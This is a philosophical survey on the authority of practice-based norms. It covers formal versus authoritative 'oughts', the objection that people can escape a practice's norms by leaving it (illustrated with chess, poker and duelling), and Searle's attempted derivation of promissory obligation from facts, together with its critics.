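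Wodak thinks that philosophers have explained formal and authoritative standards in the wrong order. They treat an authoritative standard as a formal one with something added, like a hamburger with cheese, and then can't say what has been added. He proposes that we understand authoritative standards first and formal ones as imitations of them, just as we understand a fake duck as something made to look like a real one.

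Wodak illustrates this attitude with a children's game. Some children in a wood pretend that tree stumps are bears, and run away from them. Later they tie ropes round the stumps and say that they "must" capture bears and "should" keep away from untied ones. The children accept these requirements without believing in them, and will readily say that they don't really have to capture anything. Wodak suggests that people who regard etiquette as a mere formality have the same attitude to it. They accept that the fork must go on the left, and put it there, but if pressed they would not say that it really must.

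Few people would describe their own table manners as make-believe. Wodak thinks this is partly because people seldom leave the jurisdiction of etiquette. A film ends, but a woman who never leaves her town is always subject to its manners, and a constant traveller only moves from one set of manners to another. Etiquette is also often a way of showing respect, which gives people real reasons to follow it. The same person may therefore both pretend and believe that there is a reason to answer an invitation in a certain way.

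Wodak uses this theory to answer two sceptical challenges. Foot wrote in 1971 that she had never found anyone who could explain the "ought" in "One ought to be moral". If it means "morally ought", the sentence is trivial, and if it is the "ought" of some other system, such as prudence, it only relates morality to that system. Wodak replies that anyone who can pretend to have a reason must already have the idea of a real one. Baker's challenge is that when morality and etiquette conflict, adding a third "ought" to settle the matter seems only to add another side to the conflict. Wodak replies with the example of a person who is asked to bring a heavy turkey to Thanksgiving dinner and brings a drawing of a one-ton turkey. Any real turkey is heavier, because the drawn one has no weight. Real reasons likewise defeat pretended ones without a further rule.

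McPherson and Plunkett doubt that pretence is so widespread. The remark about Sarasdat's bishop seems to be literally true, and the viewer who makes it does not appear to be pretending. They also worry that Wodak's theory may treat morality and prudence as fictions too, if these are distinct from the authoritative "ought", as the sticky situation suggests.

Their objection about chess is strong, and it weakens Wodak's answer to Foot. If a chess rule is simply a standard and not a pretended reason, a sceptic can talk about chess without relying on the idea of a real reason. Wodak needs only some formal standards to be fictions, and the children's game is a better example than most systems of etiquette. A tourist who breaks a local custom can agree that he was rude without playing along with the custom. Even if Wodak is right, he has explained only how one standard could have authority over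 another. He expressly leaves open whether morality has such authority.

### Doubts about the authoritative "ought"

Baker presents the sceptical case without fully endorsing it, partly to stop other philosophers from being so easy on themselves. He begins with a debunking explanation adapted from John Stuart Mill. Adults punish children for breaking some rules but not others. The children come to feel compelled to follow the rules they were punished for breaking, and later mistake this feeling for a property of the rules. On this account, people would feel that morality has authority whether or not it did.

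He also doubts that "authority" names a single thing. Moral norms are associated with anger, guilt and shame. Norms of evidence seem forceful because it is hard to make yourself believe something against the evidence. Someone who ignores prudence will probably suffer for it, while someone who ignores aesthetic standards misses out and may be a little annoying. These could be different psychological facts rather than examples of one thing called authority.

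Baker's most serious objection is that nobody can say what authority is without going in a circle. Suppose a host makes racist remarks at dinner. Morality requires a guest to confront him, but etiquette requires the guest to change the subject. If we say that morality overrides etiquette here because it is more important, or because the guest ought to follow it, we have to say which system's standard of importance or which system's "ought" we mean. By moral standards it is worse to be immoral than rude, but etiquette presumably requires people to follow etiquette. If every evaluation belongs to some system, no evaluation can rank the systems from outside them all.

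The circularity objection shows that "authoritative" is hard to define. The word may still be meaningful, since people understand many words that they cannot define in simpler terms. But if nobody can say what authority adds to a rule, anyone who claims to have derived an authoritative conclusion from the rules of a practice will have trouble showing that the derivation added authority.

Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, reject the category for a different reason. They think that there are real reasons and that the question of what to do has an answer, but that "authoritative normativity" adds nothing to either. On their view, reasons of morality, prudence and etiquette all belong to one set, and what someone ought to do, all things considered, depends on the balance of the whole set. The woman in the sticky situation needs to weigh her reasons for helping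 against her reasons for running, but she doesn't need a further standpoint from which to judge between morality and prudence.

They compare driving drunk with moving a pawn three squares in chess. Driving drunk is far more serious because it kills people, and adding that the reasons against it are also authoritative explains nothing more. They think that someone who asks for the authority as well is like the tourist in Gilbert Ryle's example, who has seen all the colleges and asks where Oxford University is. Reasons of etiquette and moral reasons differ in weight, as bingo winnings and a lottery jackpot differ in size, and a large enough difference in weight can look like a difference in kind.

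Howard and Laskowski hold that only mafiosi who accept *omertà*, the Mafia's code, have the reasons it provides. Someone outside the Mafia therefore has no such reasons to weigh. Moral reasons, by contrast, are reasons for everyone.

The answer about outsiders is plausible, but the claim about mafiosi revives Foot's dilemma. If accepting a code is enough to give someone a reason, people can create reasons for themselves by accepting silly or vicious rules. Howard and Laskowski allow that a mafioso may have reasons to do terrible things, but say that these reasons tend to be weak and that moral reasons defeat them. Wodak finds it implausible that such codes provide even weak reasons. A mafioso's taste for pinstriped suits may well give him a reason to wear one, but it is much harder to believe that a rule requiring extortion gives him even a slight reason to extort people.

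The dispute is also partly about the meaning of "authoritative reason". The term need only mean a consideration that really counts in favour of acting, and Howard and Laskowski believe there are such considerations. They object to treating authority as something additional. Their view doesn't solve the problem of the outsider, because someone still has to show that a practice gives people outside it reasons that belong in their total set.

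### If there are only standards

The more thorough sceptics hold that there are many standards but no authoritative "ought", a view Evan Tiffany calls deflationary normative pluralism. If they are right, many questions about outsiders would still have answers. A week after Foot's club member resigns, for example, the club's rules would settle whether they cover former members. Moral standards would apply to whether he should avoid offending his old friends, and prudential standards to whether it is worth annoying people who might give him work. But there would be no further fact about whether he *really* has a reason to keep the club's rules.

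Anyone can write a norm that applies to everyone. A standard that requires winking every thirty seconds can cover all of humanity, and nobody needs to analyse promising or argument to write it. If "binding everyone" can only mean applying to everyone, then a universal moral norm binds people only in the sense that the winking norm does. This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to derive a universal ethics from a practice.

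The pluralist view would also weaken the position of the outsider who says "I don't care about morality, so I have no reason to be moral." He usually assumes that his own desires or interests give him real reasons. On this view they do not, or they do so only in a sense in which morality does too. He and his critics are both right, because he has no reason according to his own preferences but has one according to morality. The amoral man in Foot's 1972 paper had an advantage over his critics only because Foot assumed that reasons came from desires.

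Pluralists can still say that some standards make more difference to people's lives than others. McPherson and Plunkett mention that some property other than authority might separate morality from treehouse rules, an idea that Jack Woods has developed. Pluralists can also point out that cruelty hurts people, while going bareheaded in a treehouse does not. But they cannot say that such differences make it correct, apart from any particular standard, to choose morality over the treehouse rules.

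Wodak thinks we should not accept this consequence, and gives a real case. A pimp called Kevin told an interviewer that he had beaten a woman he was fond of because she had disobeyed him and the rules among pimps required a punishment. He knew the beating was immoral. A pluralist can say that Kevin acted wrongly by moral standards, and that letting the matter go would have been wrong by the pimps' standards. Most people will want to add that he followed the wrong standard, but a pluralist can say this only from within some further standard. This is a strong reason to resist pluralism, although it relies on the conviction that Baker's debunking explanation tries to undermine.

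Baker is uneasy about the view as well. He imagines having to choose between being wise and being good when he cannot be both. If no standard is superior to the others, perhaps he can only choose arbitrarily. When he asks whether he should choose arbitrarily, he finds that the answer is obviously yes and "just as obviously no". A pluralist could treat that "no" as based on one more standard, but a person who has to choose would then need to ask whether to follow that standard too.

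## The evasion objection

The evasion objection holds that norms drawn from a practice do not bind people who stay out of it, leave it or have no reason to take part. The name is not an established term. Philosophers usually express the worry by saying that people can opt out, or by asking "Why should I care?"

The objection can be set out in six steps:

1. The norms of a practice do not by themselves give outsiders an authoritative reason to act.
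2. They give a participant an authoritative reason only if the participant has a reason to take part, and the norms cannot supply that reason.
3. Every ordinary practice has outsiders, or could have participants with no reason to take part.
4. So the norms of an ordinary practice do not by themselves give everyone an authoritative reason to act.
5. A moral requirement gives everyone an authoritative reason to act.
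6. So the norms of an ordinary practice cannot by themselves establish a moral requirement.

Step 1 allows that norms can apply to outsiders. For example, the hat rule in Lyra's treehouse applies to the visiting adult without giving the adult a reason to put on a hat.

Step 2 is a common view about games. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, defends the attempt to ground morality in the nature of agency, but he agrees that chess binds only people who have a good enough reason to play, and that nobody can derive that reason from the rules of chess alone. He later argued that pointing out what a practice requires can only pass on authority that comes from outside the practice. For example, a teacher who has a good reason to play chess with a lonely pupil thereby has a reason to move the pieces legally, but the rules have no authority over someone with no reason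 to play.

Step 5 is a claim about morality, and Foot denied it in 1972. Anyone who agrees with her can accept the first four steps and still try to derive morality from a practice. The objection therefore works only against people who want a morality with authority over everyone.

### Five people at the chessboard

The rules of chess don't apply to a passer-by who never joined the game, so citing them won't persuade him to sit down. Someone could tell him that chess is absorbing, or that the player needs an opponent, but as Ferrero points out, arguing about whether to play is not part of playing. The example shows only that the jurisdiction of chess is limited. The passer-by might still have excellent reasons to learn the game.

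Having once joined a practice does not settle whether its norms still apply. Suppose a chess player who is in check leaves the game to catch a train. She was subject to the rules while she was playing, but it would be strange to say that she is still failing to move her king after she has left.

The insincere participant is harder to classify. Ferrero imagines someone who only goes through the motions of chess, perhaps because a gunman is forcing her to. Her moves may look exactly like a good player's, but she would make an illegal move at once if it served her real purpose. Ferrero concludes that she is only pretending to play. Suits (1973), a philosopher of sport, likewise held that playing a game requires what he called the lusory attitude, roughly a willingness to accept the rules so that the game can take place. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, considers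 the milder case of an opponent who intends to lose. He thinks it ordinarily makes no difference whether we describe the opponent as playing chess or as playing chess with the intention of losing, although the fuller description includes something important about him.

The rules may still bind the woman at gunpoint even if she isn't really playing. Suppose she moves a rook diagonally. Her opponent, who doesn't know about the gunman, will object that the move is illegal, and "I was only pretending to play" is a weak reply. For most purposes, chess players treat anyone who sits down and makes moves as subject to the rules, whatever that person intends. The same issue arises for promising, since a speaker may say "I promise" without meaning to do anything.

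Some beginners play a game exactly like chess except that players may ignore an attack on the king, and win by capturing the opponent's king. In their game it is usually wise to protect an attacked king, but no rule requires it. If a purist tells them that responding to check is essential to chess, they can agree and say they are playing something else. Ferrero describes a similar character, the "chess-shmayer", who closely resembles a chess player but lacks the aim of chess and is happy without it.

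These beginners are a bigger problem for a moral argument than the passer-by, who gives up whatever is good about chess. The beginners keep nearly all of it and drop only the unwanted norm. So a philosopher who shows that nobody can take part in a practice without being subject to a certain norm must also consider whether people could manage just as well with a close substitute. Playing a substitute does not excuse deception, however. A beginner who lets a stranger believe that they are playing ordinary chess, and then captures the stranger's king, has misled the stranger, which is wrong for reasons that don't depend on the rules of either game.

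The last person is playing but has no reason to care about winning. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes a classification of players from Suits's best-known book that may complicate this. A "trifler" recognizes the rules of a game but not its goal, a cheat recognizes the goal but not the rules, a player recognizes both, and a spoilsport recognizes neither. If players must recognize the goal, someone who makes legal moves without trying to win is a trifler, not a player.

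But a person can try to win without having any reason to. Imagine a man still playing chess against a computer at two in the morning. He is trying to win out of habit, though he no longer enjoys it and nothing depends on the result. According to the norms of chess, he ought to take the bishop, but he really ought to go to bed. Unlike with the other four, the norms of chess plainly still apply to him, but he has no authoritative reason to follow them. The philosopher David Enoch uses a similarly indifferent player to argue against constitutivism.

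### Complying, transgressing and sidestepping

Neither the player who catches a train nor the man at the computer follows the norms of chess, but only he is still subject to them. Hanson (2025) gives the most careful account of this difference in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*. She had already set it out in a 2024 draft, *How and When to be a Constitutivist*.

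In Hanson's main example, a chess player should move her queen to e5. Before she does, she gets a phone call she has to take, and she never returns to the game. She has not complied, because she never moved the queen. But she hasn't done anything wrong by the standards of chess either, because those standards apply to what people do in a particular game only while they are playing it. They don't determine whether she should keep playing.

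Hanson concludes that there are three ways to respond to a norm of this kind:

- To comply is to stay in the activity and do what the norm says.
- To transgress is to stay in the activity and do the opposite.
- To sidestep is to leave the activity, and with it the norm's jurisdiction.

The player needs to leave only the game in question. If she is playing several opponents at once, she can avoid the duty to move her queen on one board by quitting that game, and she can keep playing the others.

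Prohibitions work differently. Suppose the player should not move her knight. If she leaves to take the call, she does not move it, so she has not broken the norm. To break it she would have to move the knight, which would put her back in the game. To put Hanson's point formally, let T(x) mean that x is taking part in the game, and M(x) that x makes a move M that exists only within it. If a norm requires participants to do A, a person who fails to do A has broken it only if T(x) is true. But M(x) entails T(x), so everyone who makes the move is subject to a norm forbidding it.

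This depends on describing the forbidden act as a move. A child who picks up a wooden knight in a shop has not moved a knight in the sense that matters to chess. Nor do prohibitions bind outsiders more firmly than positive norms do. Outsiders cannot break a prohibition only because they cannot make the move it forbids, so the passer-by complies with every prohibition in chess without being subject to any of them.

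### Dogs at a convention centre

Hanson uses the contrast between positive and negative norms to argue that epistemic norms, the norms of belief and inquiry, belong to a practice. She borrows an example from Adam Leite, who imagines standing near a door at a convention centre. Everyone who has come out so far has had a dog. Leite has good evidence that the next person will have one too, but he has other things on his mind and never forms the belief. He does not seem irrational. But believing a contradiction always seems to be a mistake. So people are sometimes faultless when they don't do what a positive epistemic norm requires, but never when they do what a negative one forbids. Hanson thinks the best explanation is that both kinds of norm apply only to people engaged in a certain activity.

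Hanson rejects three other explanations. The first is that epistemic norms lack authority. If that were so, ignoring the negative norms should be as harmless as ignoring the positive ones. It would also mean that Leite is doing badly by epistemic standards that don't matter, but he does not seem to be doing badly even by those standards. The second, held by some philosophers, is that there are no positive epistemic duties. But a person who really wants to know whether the next visitor will have a dog, and has all this evidence, surely ought to form the belief. The third, held by others, is that epistemic duties apply only to questions a person is considering. Hanson thinks this view gives the right answers but does not explain why only the positive duties can lapse harmlessly.

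On her own account, the relevant activity is considering whether a particular claim is true. Leite is not considering whether the next person will have a dog, so the norm does not apply to him. But someone who believes a contradiction must be considering the matter, so the norm must apply to them.

Hanson's account is more attractive for idle questions about dogs than for questions people would rather not face. Suppose a man starts to wonder whether his business partner is stealing. The financial records increasingly point to theft, and he stops thinking about it because he doesn't want to know. On Hanson's account, he seems to have sidestepped the duty to believe that his partner is a thief, yet he seems a clear example of someone mishandling evidence. Hanson could reply that the man went wrong before he stopped, or that his fault is cowardice rather than a breach of an epistemic norm. The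 second reply seems to fit better if the man stops just before the evidence becomes conclusive. It also implies that leaving an activity can be a fault even when none of the activity's own norms forbids it.

### Two kinds of escape

In Hanson's terms, a norm has normative force in its own right if it gives people an authoritative reason by itself. She calls a norm normatively escapable if it lacks such force, and jurisdictionally escapable if people can leave its jurisdiction. Unlike the chess player on the phone, a guest who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner does break a rule, but on the view Hanson takes from Foot, breaking a rule of etiquette doesn't matter in itself.

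Hanson distinguishes the two kinds of escapability by asking whether a person can do the opposite of what a norm requires without being at fault. If not, the norm is inescapable in both ways. If so, she asks whether the act is still wrong according to the norm. The guest's act is still wrong, so that norm is normatively escapable, but the chess player's is not, so that norm is jurisdictionally escapable.

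The test works well for positive norms but gives the wrong result for prohibitions. Anyone who believes a contradiction is at fault, so the test implies that the norm against believing contradictions is jurisdictionally inescapable. Yet Hanson holds that this norm, too, applies only to people who are considering the matter. It would be simpler to ask whether the norm still applies to someone who has left the activity.

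Because the two kinds of escape are independent, there are four possible combinations. Hanson tentatively fills them as follows:

| | No normative force of its own | Normative force of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **People can leave its jurisdiction** | Chess | Epistemic norms |
| **People cannot leave its jurisdiction** | Etiquette | Morality |

Chess is classified correctly. Its norms stop applying to the player who takes the phone call, but they still apply to the man at the computer, even though he has no reason to follow them.

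Hanson says she is inclined to put etiquette where she does, but does not argue for it. The placement is doubtful, because a person can avoid the rule about flip-flops by declining the invitation. People can't easily leave etiquette as a whole, since someone who skips the dinner will meet other people somewhere else. But the same is true of epistemic norms. A person can stop considering whether the next visitor will have a dog, but nobody who is awake and thinking can stop considering every question. Hanson seems to judge epistemic norms one question at a time and etiquette as a whole. If she treated them alike, they would probably be in the same row.

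Her argument also concerns only the row for epistemic norms. She believes these norms have normative force of their own, but says she has not argued for it. *Categorical Norms and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse* criticizes Allan Hazlett's view that epistemic evaluation is relative to convention, on the ground that conventions could produce inescapable epistemic norms but not categorical ones. If that is right, showing that nobody can escape the norms of belief would not be enough to show that they have authority.

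Hanson reports what she takes to be a mainstream view of morality. On the view in Foot's 1972 paper, morality would belong in the same cell as etiquette. People can avoid some moral norms. For example, they can avoid the duty to be faithful to a spouse by never marrying. They cannot avoid the norm against cruelty in this way, because giving up an activity would never make it acceptable to torture someone. At least some moral norms therefore seem to belong in the bottom row, and these are the hardest to derive from a practice that people can leave.

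Hanson's distinction also casts doubt on step 2 of the evasion objection. She rightly denies that a practice's norms lack real authority over those who stay just because people can leave. Chess norms lack authority of their own, but other practices might differ, and she asks why some of their norms could not have authority as a basic fact that nothing further explains. Perhaps they could, but Foot's devotee of etiquette could make the same claim about etiquette, so a philosopher who relies on such a basic fact needs some way to show that one practice has this authority and another does not. Even then, the norms would have authority only over participants. Hanson herself thinks that constitutivism is an awkward fit for morality unless its defenders can show that nobody can stop the activity in question.

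### Debts that outlast the game

Leaving a game does not always free someone from its rules as fully as it does the player on the phone. Suppose a man loses £50 on credit at poker and then gets up from the table. He no longer has to bet, fold or wait his turn, but he still owes the money. If he never pays, he has broken a rule of the game even though he has stopped playing.

The duty to move a queen has this form:

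If x is taking part now, x ought to make the move now.

The debt has another:

If x lost the money while taking part, x ought to pay it later, whether or not x is still taking part.

Leaving a practice can prevent new obligations from arising without cancelling old ones. For example, a tenant who moves out owes no rent for the period after the tenancy ends, but still owes any unpaid rent from before.

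Hanson could say that the poker player has not left the activity, because it includes settling up and continues until he pays. That would save her claim that people who leave an activity also leave the jurisdiction of its norms, but it would mean that a participant cannot always leave by walking away. Either way, the player can't evade the debt by announcing that he has stopped playing.

He probably also has an authoritative reason to pay, because he would have taken the others' money if he had won, and they played on the understanding that he would pay if he lost. This reason rests on fairness and on other people's expectations, and it doesn't apply to someone who never played. Lasting obligations therefore answer the evasion objection for some people who have left a practice, but not for those who never joined it.

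### Practices that forbid leaving

Some practices have rules against leaving. A soldier who deserts does not escape military law, because desertion is itself an offence under it. Hanson's chess example works best for a casual game, since tournament rules usually forbid players to leave the playing venue without the arbiter's permission, and the clock keeps running while a player is on the phone.

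A rule against leaving can widen a practice's jurisdiction, but citing it cannot by itself answer someone who questions the whole practice. Suppose Lyra's treehouse club forbids its members ever to resign. A member who resigns anyway has broken a club rule. But if she asks why she should care about the club's rules, citing the rule against resigning doesn't help, because it is one of the rules she is asking about. She could ask the same question about a further rule against breaking that one.

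She can ask this without first leaving the club. Ferrero notes that people often stand outside a practice when they consider whether to take part in it, even while still engaged in it. A soldier on guard duty can wonder whether he ought to desert. He may have strong reasons to stay, such as the safety of the people he guards or an oath he took freely. But if the army is carrying out a massacre, the rule against desertion gives him no good reason to remain and help.

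### Practices entered at birth

Other practices give people no opportunity to stay out. A child born in France to two American parents is usually a United States citizen from birth, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. She may grow up without ever visiting the country and still have to file American tax returns. "I never joined" is true in that she never chose to, but the law still applies to her. Renouncing her citizenship generally ends her liability as a citizen for later years, but she will still owe any tax already due.

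The demand is harder to justify to her than to the poker player, who chose to sit down. She accepted no risk and made no agreement. If she has an authoritative reason to pay, it must come from something else, such as benefits she has received or the fairness of the tax. A person who has never lived in the country may reasonably doubt both.

Being born into a practice cannot give its norms the authority they lack. A caste system may assign a child to a hereditary occupation and forbid her to marry outside her group. These rules apply to her from birth, though not to a child born elsewhere, and her neighbours may make them very hard to escape. But this does not show that she has any reason to obey them apart from what her neighbours will do if she doesn't.

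## Promising and the derivation of "ought" from "is"

Promising creates obligations that people take on deliberately, one at a time, by saying certain words to someone else. If any practice gives its participants authoritative reasons to act, promising is a likely candidate, and Searle chose it in 1964 for his attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". He was arguing against the thesis, usually traced to David Hume, that no set of purely factual statements entails a statement of value.

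### From Jones's words to Jones's obligation

The derivation has five lines:

1. Jones told Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. In saying this, Jones made a promise to pay.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to get from each line to the next, and argues that none of them has to be a value judgment:

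| Step | What Searle adds | What kind of premise he thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise, and those conditions held. | A fact about English usage and a fact about the occasion |
| 2 to 3 | To promise is to place oneself under an obligation. | True by definition |
| 3 to 4 | People who place themselves under an obligation are under it, other things being equal, and other things are equal. | A tautology and a condition that need not involve evaluation |
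| 4 to 5 | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal, and other things are equal. | The same |

The first step requires, among other things, that Smith be present, that both men be conscious and speak English, and that Jones not be joking, drugged, hypnotized or acting in a play. Searle admits the list is a little vague but thinks everything on it is an ordinary matter of fact.

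The phrase "other things being equal" covers two kinds of exception. Smith might release Jones from the promise, which would end the obligation. Or Jones might need the five dollars to meet a more important obligation, in which case he would still have an obligation to Smith but perhaps ought not to fulfil it.

Deciding whether such an exception applies often takes a value judgment, and critics objected that Searle had assumed one without saying so. He replied that if nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, there is nothing to evaluate. He was also willing to move the phrase into the conclusion, making it "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, thinks this answers the objection, because a qualified moral conclusion is still a moral conclusion. That seems right, and the more serious problem is in the first two steps.

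Searle wanted to conclude that Jones ought to pay, "period", whether or not he wants people to trust him.

### Questions inside and outside the institution

An obvious objection is that the derivation relies on the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle answers that this principle is a tautology, and that philosophers miss this because they confuse two questions. Within the institution of promising, "Ought one to keep one's promises?" is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. The same words can also be a clumsy way of asking whether people should accept the institution at all, which is a real question, but Searle says it is not about any particular promise.

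Rawls made a similar point about the batter who wants a fourth strike. But a batter who knows the rules can still wonder whether to go on playing. Jones can likewise wonder whether the institution of promising gives him any reason to pay five dollars, and calling his question external does not answer it.

Searle also considers an anthropologist who studies English speakers and works through all five lines. She might use line 2 to mean only that Jones did what these people call promising, and line 5 to mean only that, according to them, he ought to pay. Her conclusion would then be a factual claim about their opinions. Searle replies that this reported version of the argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with the original, in which the words have their ordinary meaning.

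He is right about that, but Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving 'Ought' from 'Is'*, explains why the anthropologist still matters. Words such as "infidel" have factual conditions of use and also carry a judgment. A historian can establish that a man met all the crusaders' conditions for being an infidel and still refuse to call him one. Flew thinks "promise" works the same way. The facts about Jones's utterance justify the detached statement that he did what people call promising. To conclude that he ought to pay, the speaker has to use the word without reservation, as someone who accepts the institution. Flew adds that it would be perverse not to accept the institution of promising, since no tolerable social life could do without it. But that is a reason for accepting the institution, and the derivation was supposed to work without one.

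### Hare's choice between a report and a commitment

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made the most influential reply in *The Promising Game* (1964). He combines Searle's first two steps into the rule that anyone who says "I hereby promise" under the right conditions is obliged to do what they said, and then asks what sort of statement this rule is.

Hare compares it with a rule of baseball, that whenever certain things happen to a player, the player is out and obliged to leave the field. This is easy to confuse with the statement that *according to the rules of baseball* such a player is obliged to leave. That statement is a tautology, because baseball is by definition the game with those rules. The rule itself is not a tautology, because following it requires the player to actually leave the field, not just to speak correctly.

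To show that the same holds for promising, Hare imagines a society whose members have obligations, such as feeding their children, but no way of creating obligations by speaking. An inventive member suggests that they start saying "I hereby place myself under an obligation". The others can't see how saying this could create an obligation. The inventor has to ask them to adopt a new principle, that anyone who uses this phrase in saying they will do something must do it. If they agree, they will have to *do* things they did not have to do before, so they have accepted more than new vocabulary.

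According to Hare, Searle therefore has two options. If the rule is a report that English speakers have such an institution and accept its requirements, it is factual, but it supports only the conclusion that English speakers think Jones ought to pay. If the rule is to support the conclusion that he ought to pay, whoever asserts it has to accept the principle behind it. Accepting that principle is a moral commitment, which a person can decline to make without misunderstanding any words.

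Hare also explains why the derivation looks so convincing. "Promising" can mean either saying certain words in certain conditions, which makes the first step true by definition, or taking on an obligation, which makes the second step true by definition, but no single meaning does both. Sikora (1975), in *Facts, Promising and Obligation*, locates the problem in the same place. He agrees with Searle that a promise entails at least some obligation, but denies that the facts alone can establish that someone has promised.

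Hare's argument succeeds against the derivation as Searle first stated it. Hare objects only to the idea that the existence of the institution settles whether people ought to keep their promises. He does not think people may break promises whenever they reject the institution, because he holds that breaking a promise is normally a serious kind of deceit. He asks himself whether he would be willing to have others deceive him in this way, finds that he would not, and so cannot accept a general principle that allows it.

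### Godwin, Wellington and the rules of duelling

Pigden restates Hare's objection without relying on Hare's theory of moral language. If it were true by definition that people ought to keep their promises, other things being equal, nobody could deny it without misunderstanding promises. But the English radical William Godwin denied it in 1793, and he plainly understood what a promise was. He held the eccentric view that a promise makes no difference to what a person ought to do. He thought that if what they promised is just, they ought to do it because it is just, and if it is unjust, they ought not to do it.

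The objection is easier to see with a practice that has died out. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against the nation's liberties under a pretence of Protestant zeal. He refused to apologize, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Pigden writes out a derivation that follows Searle's closely:

1. Wellington sent Winchilsea certain words after a public insult.
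2. Wellington thereby issued a valid challenge.
3. He thereby placed Winchilsea under an obligation to apologize or fight.
4. Winchilsea was under that obligation.
5. Winchilsea ought to have apologized or fought.

Hardly anyone today would accept the last line. The facts establish only that, according to the rules of duelling, Winchilsea ought to have apologized or fought. Pigden concludes that Searle, too, has shown only that, according to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay.

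Searle had an answer to examples of this kind in *Speech Acts* (1969). He considered the objection that, on his view, any institution could impose obligations on anyone, and replied that the notion of an obligation is "essentially contractual". People must in some way accept or undertake their obligations. On this account, Winchilsea had no obligation because he had not agreed to be challenged, whereas Jones had one because he made the promise himself.

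Pigden calls this a convenient fiction. In the Greek legend, Orestes was obliged to avenge his father and not to kill his mother, and he consented to neither obligation. Hume pointed out that subjects in most of the world believed they were born with a duty to obey their rulers. These examples show at least that people can think of an obligation without thinking of consent, which is enough to cast doubt on Searle's claim about the concept of obligation.

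Even if Searle were right about consent, the derivation would fail. Suppose Winchilsea had joined a club whose members all agree to accept each other's challenges. He has now consented, and the club's rules clearly require him to fight, but it is doubtful that he has any good reason to shoot at the prime minister. The consent reply also implies that a practice's norms do not bind outsiders. If people have only the obligations they have undertaken, someone who never makes a promise has no promissory obligations.

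Pigden argues that Searle needs an extra premise to reach a moral conclusion about Jones, namely that if Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising, then he morally ought to pay. This is a bridge principle, one from outside a practice that gives someone a reason to do what the practice requires. It may well be true, but the rules of promising cannot supply it, just as the rules of duelling could not supply one for Winchilsea.

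### Searle's later versions

In *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, Tsohatzidis (2020) describes how Searle revised the argument in 1969. Searle dropped the troublesome phrase "other things being equal" and concluded only that Jones ought to pay *as regards that obligation*. A stronger obligation could then outweigh the promise without making the conclusion false. Searle also said that he was concerned with an institutional obligation, not a moral one. These changes make the argument easier to defend, but they also bring its conclusion closer to the one Pigden is willing to grant.

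In later work Searle treated promises as the clearest case of a reason that does not depend on desire. Jones can't dismiss the obligation as something other people imposed on him, because he created it on purpose. That is a good reply to someone who thinks all reasons come from desires, but it doesn't explain how an intention to create a reason could succeed. A man doesn't acquire a reason to stand on one leg by announcing to an empty room that he now has one. Jones's case may differ because Smith is there to hear him. If so, the explanation needs to include Smith's position.

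Tsohatzidis also argues that some promises create no obligation. Suppose Tom hears the story of Othello, takes it for news, and promises to protect Desdemona. He has made a promise but has no obligation to protect her, because she doesn't exist. The same is true if he promises to find a friend's lost wallet when the friend never had one. These cases refute the claim that every promise entails an obligation to do the thing promised. Searle could fix this fairly easily, though, by adding the factual premise that the people and things mentioned in the promise exist.

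A second problem is harder to fix. Searle came to hold that all institutional facts involve rights and duties, and that it is an institutional fact that certain sounds are an English sentence. If so, even "Jones said, 'I hereby promise'" reports a fact that involves rights and duties. By Searle's own standards, that makes the statement evaluative, so the argument no longer starts from an "is".

### Hindriks and collective acceptance

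The philosopher Frank Hindriks thinks critics have underestimated the argument because Searle never set out its structure. *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument* (2013) divides Searle's constitutive rules into two parts. One part specifies which things have a certain status. In the United States, for example, a piece of paper issued by the Federal Reserve is money. The other, which Hindriks calls a status rule, specifies what the status amounts to. Money, for instance, is by definition something people can use to buy things.

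For promising, his version runs as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a promise is obliged to do as promised.
2. A rule about what counts as a promise is in force if and only if the group collectively accepts it.
3. The group collectively accepts that anyone who says "I hereby promise" in the right context makes a promise.
4. The context is right, and Jones says the words.
5. Therefore Jones has made a promise, and is obliged to do as he promised.

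Hindriks regards the first premise as a definition, the second as a conceptual truth, and the other two as plain facts. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or deny that the premises are all factual.

Collective acceptance, as Hindriks uses the term, does not require approval. When the Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election in favour of George Bush, Al Gore said that he strongly disagreed with the decision but accepted it. If acceptance required approval, the third premise would be partly about people's values, though it would still only describe them.

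The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A group can't make reindeer fly by accepting that they do, so why should it be able to make Jones obliged by accepting that he is? Hindriks admits that Searle has no convincing answer, and borrows one from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. In her view, people who openly express to each other that they are ready to accept something together become jointly committed to it, and each owes it to the others to uphold it. For instance, a committee member who contradicts the committee's position in public must make clear that she is speaking for herself. Gilbert calls such obligations social rather than moral. They give people sufficient reason to act even against their own preferences, unless there are moral reasons not to.

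Gilbert offers two arguments that promissory obligations are of this social kind. The first is that they remain when they conflict. Someone who has made two incompatible promises still has both obligations, whereas if Jane is on her way to help a child with a hurt arm and an elderly woman collapses in front of her, Jane is no longer morally required to go to the child first. The second is that a promise is owed to a particular person, who has a right to its performance. Hindriks thinks critics have yet to answer these arguments properly, though he anticipates the reply that moral obligations can also remain when they conflict and be owed to particular people. That reply is a good one, because Jane may well owe the child an explanation if she passes the child by, and the duty not to hit Smith seems to be owed to Smith.

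The duel is also a problem for this version. Gentlemen in 1829 largely did collectively accept the rules of duelling, so Hindriks's premises would seem to give Winchilsea a genuine social obligation to apologize or fight. Gilbert, who holds that even immoral promises create obligations, might accept this and say that morality outweighs the obligation. But then we can know that someone has a social obligation without knowing whether they ought to fulfil it, which is close to what Pigden said about the rules of promising.

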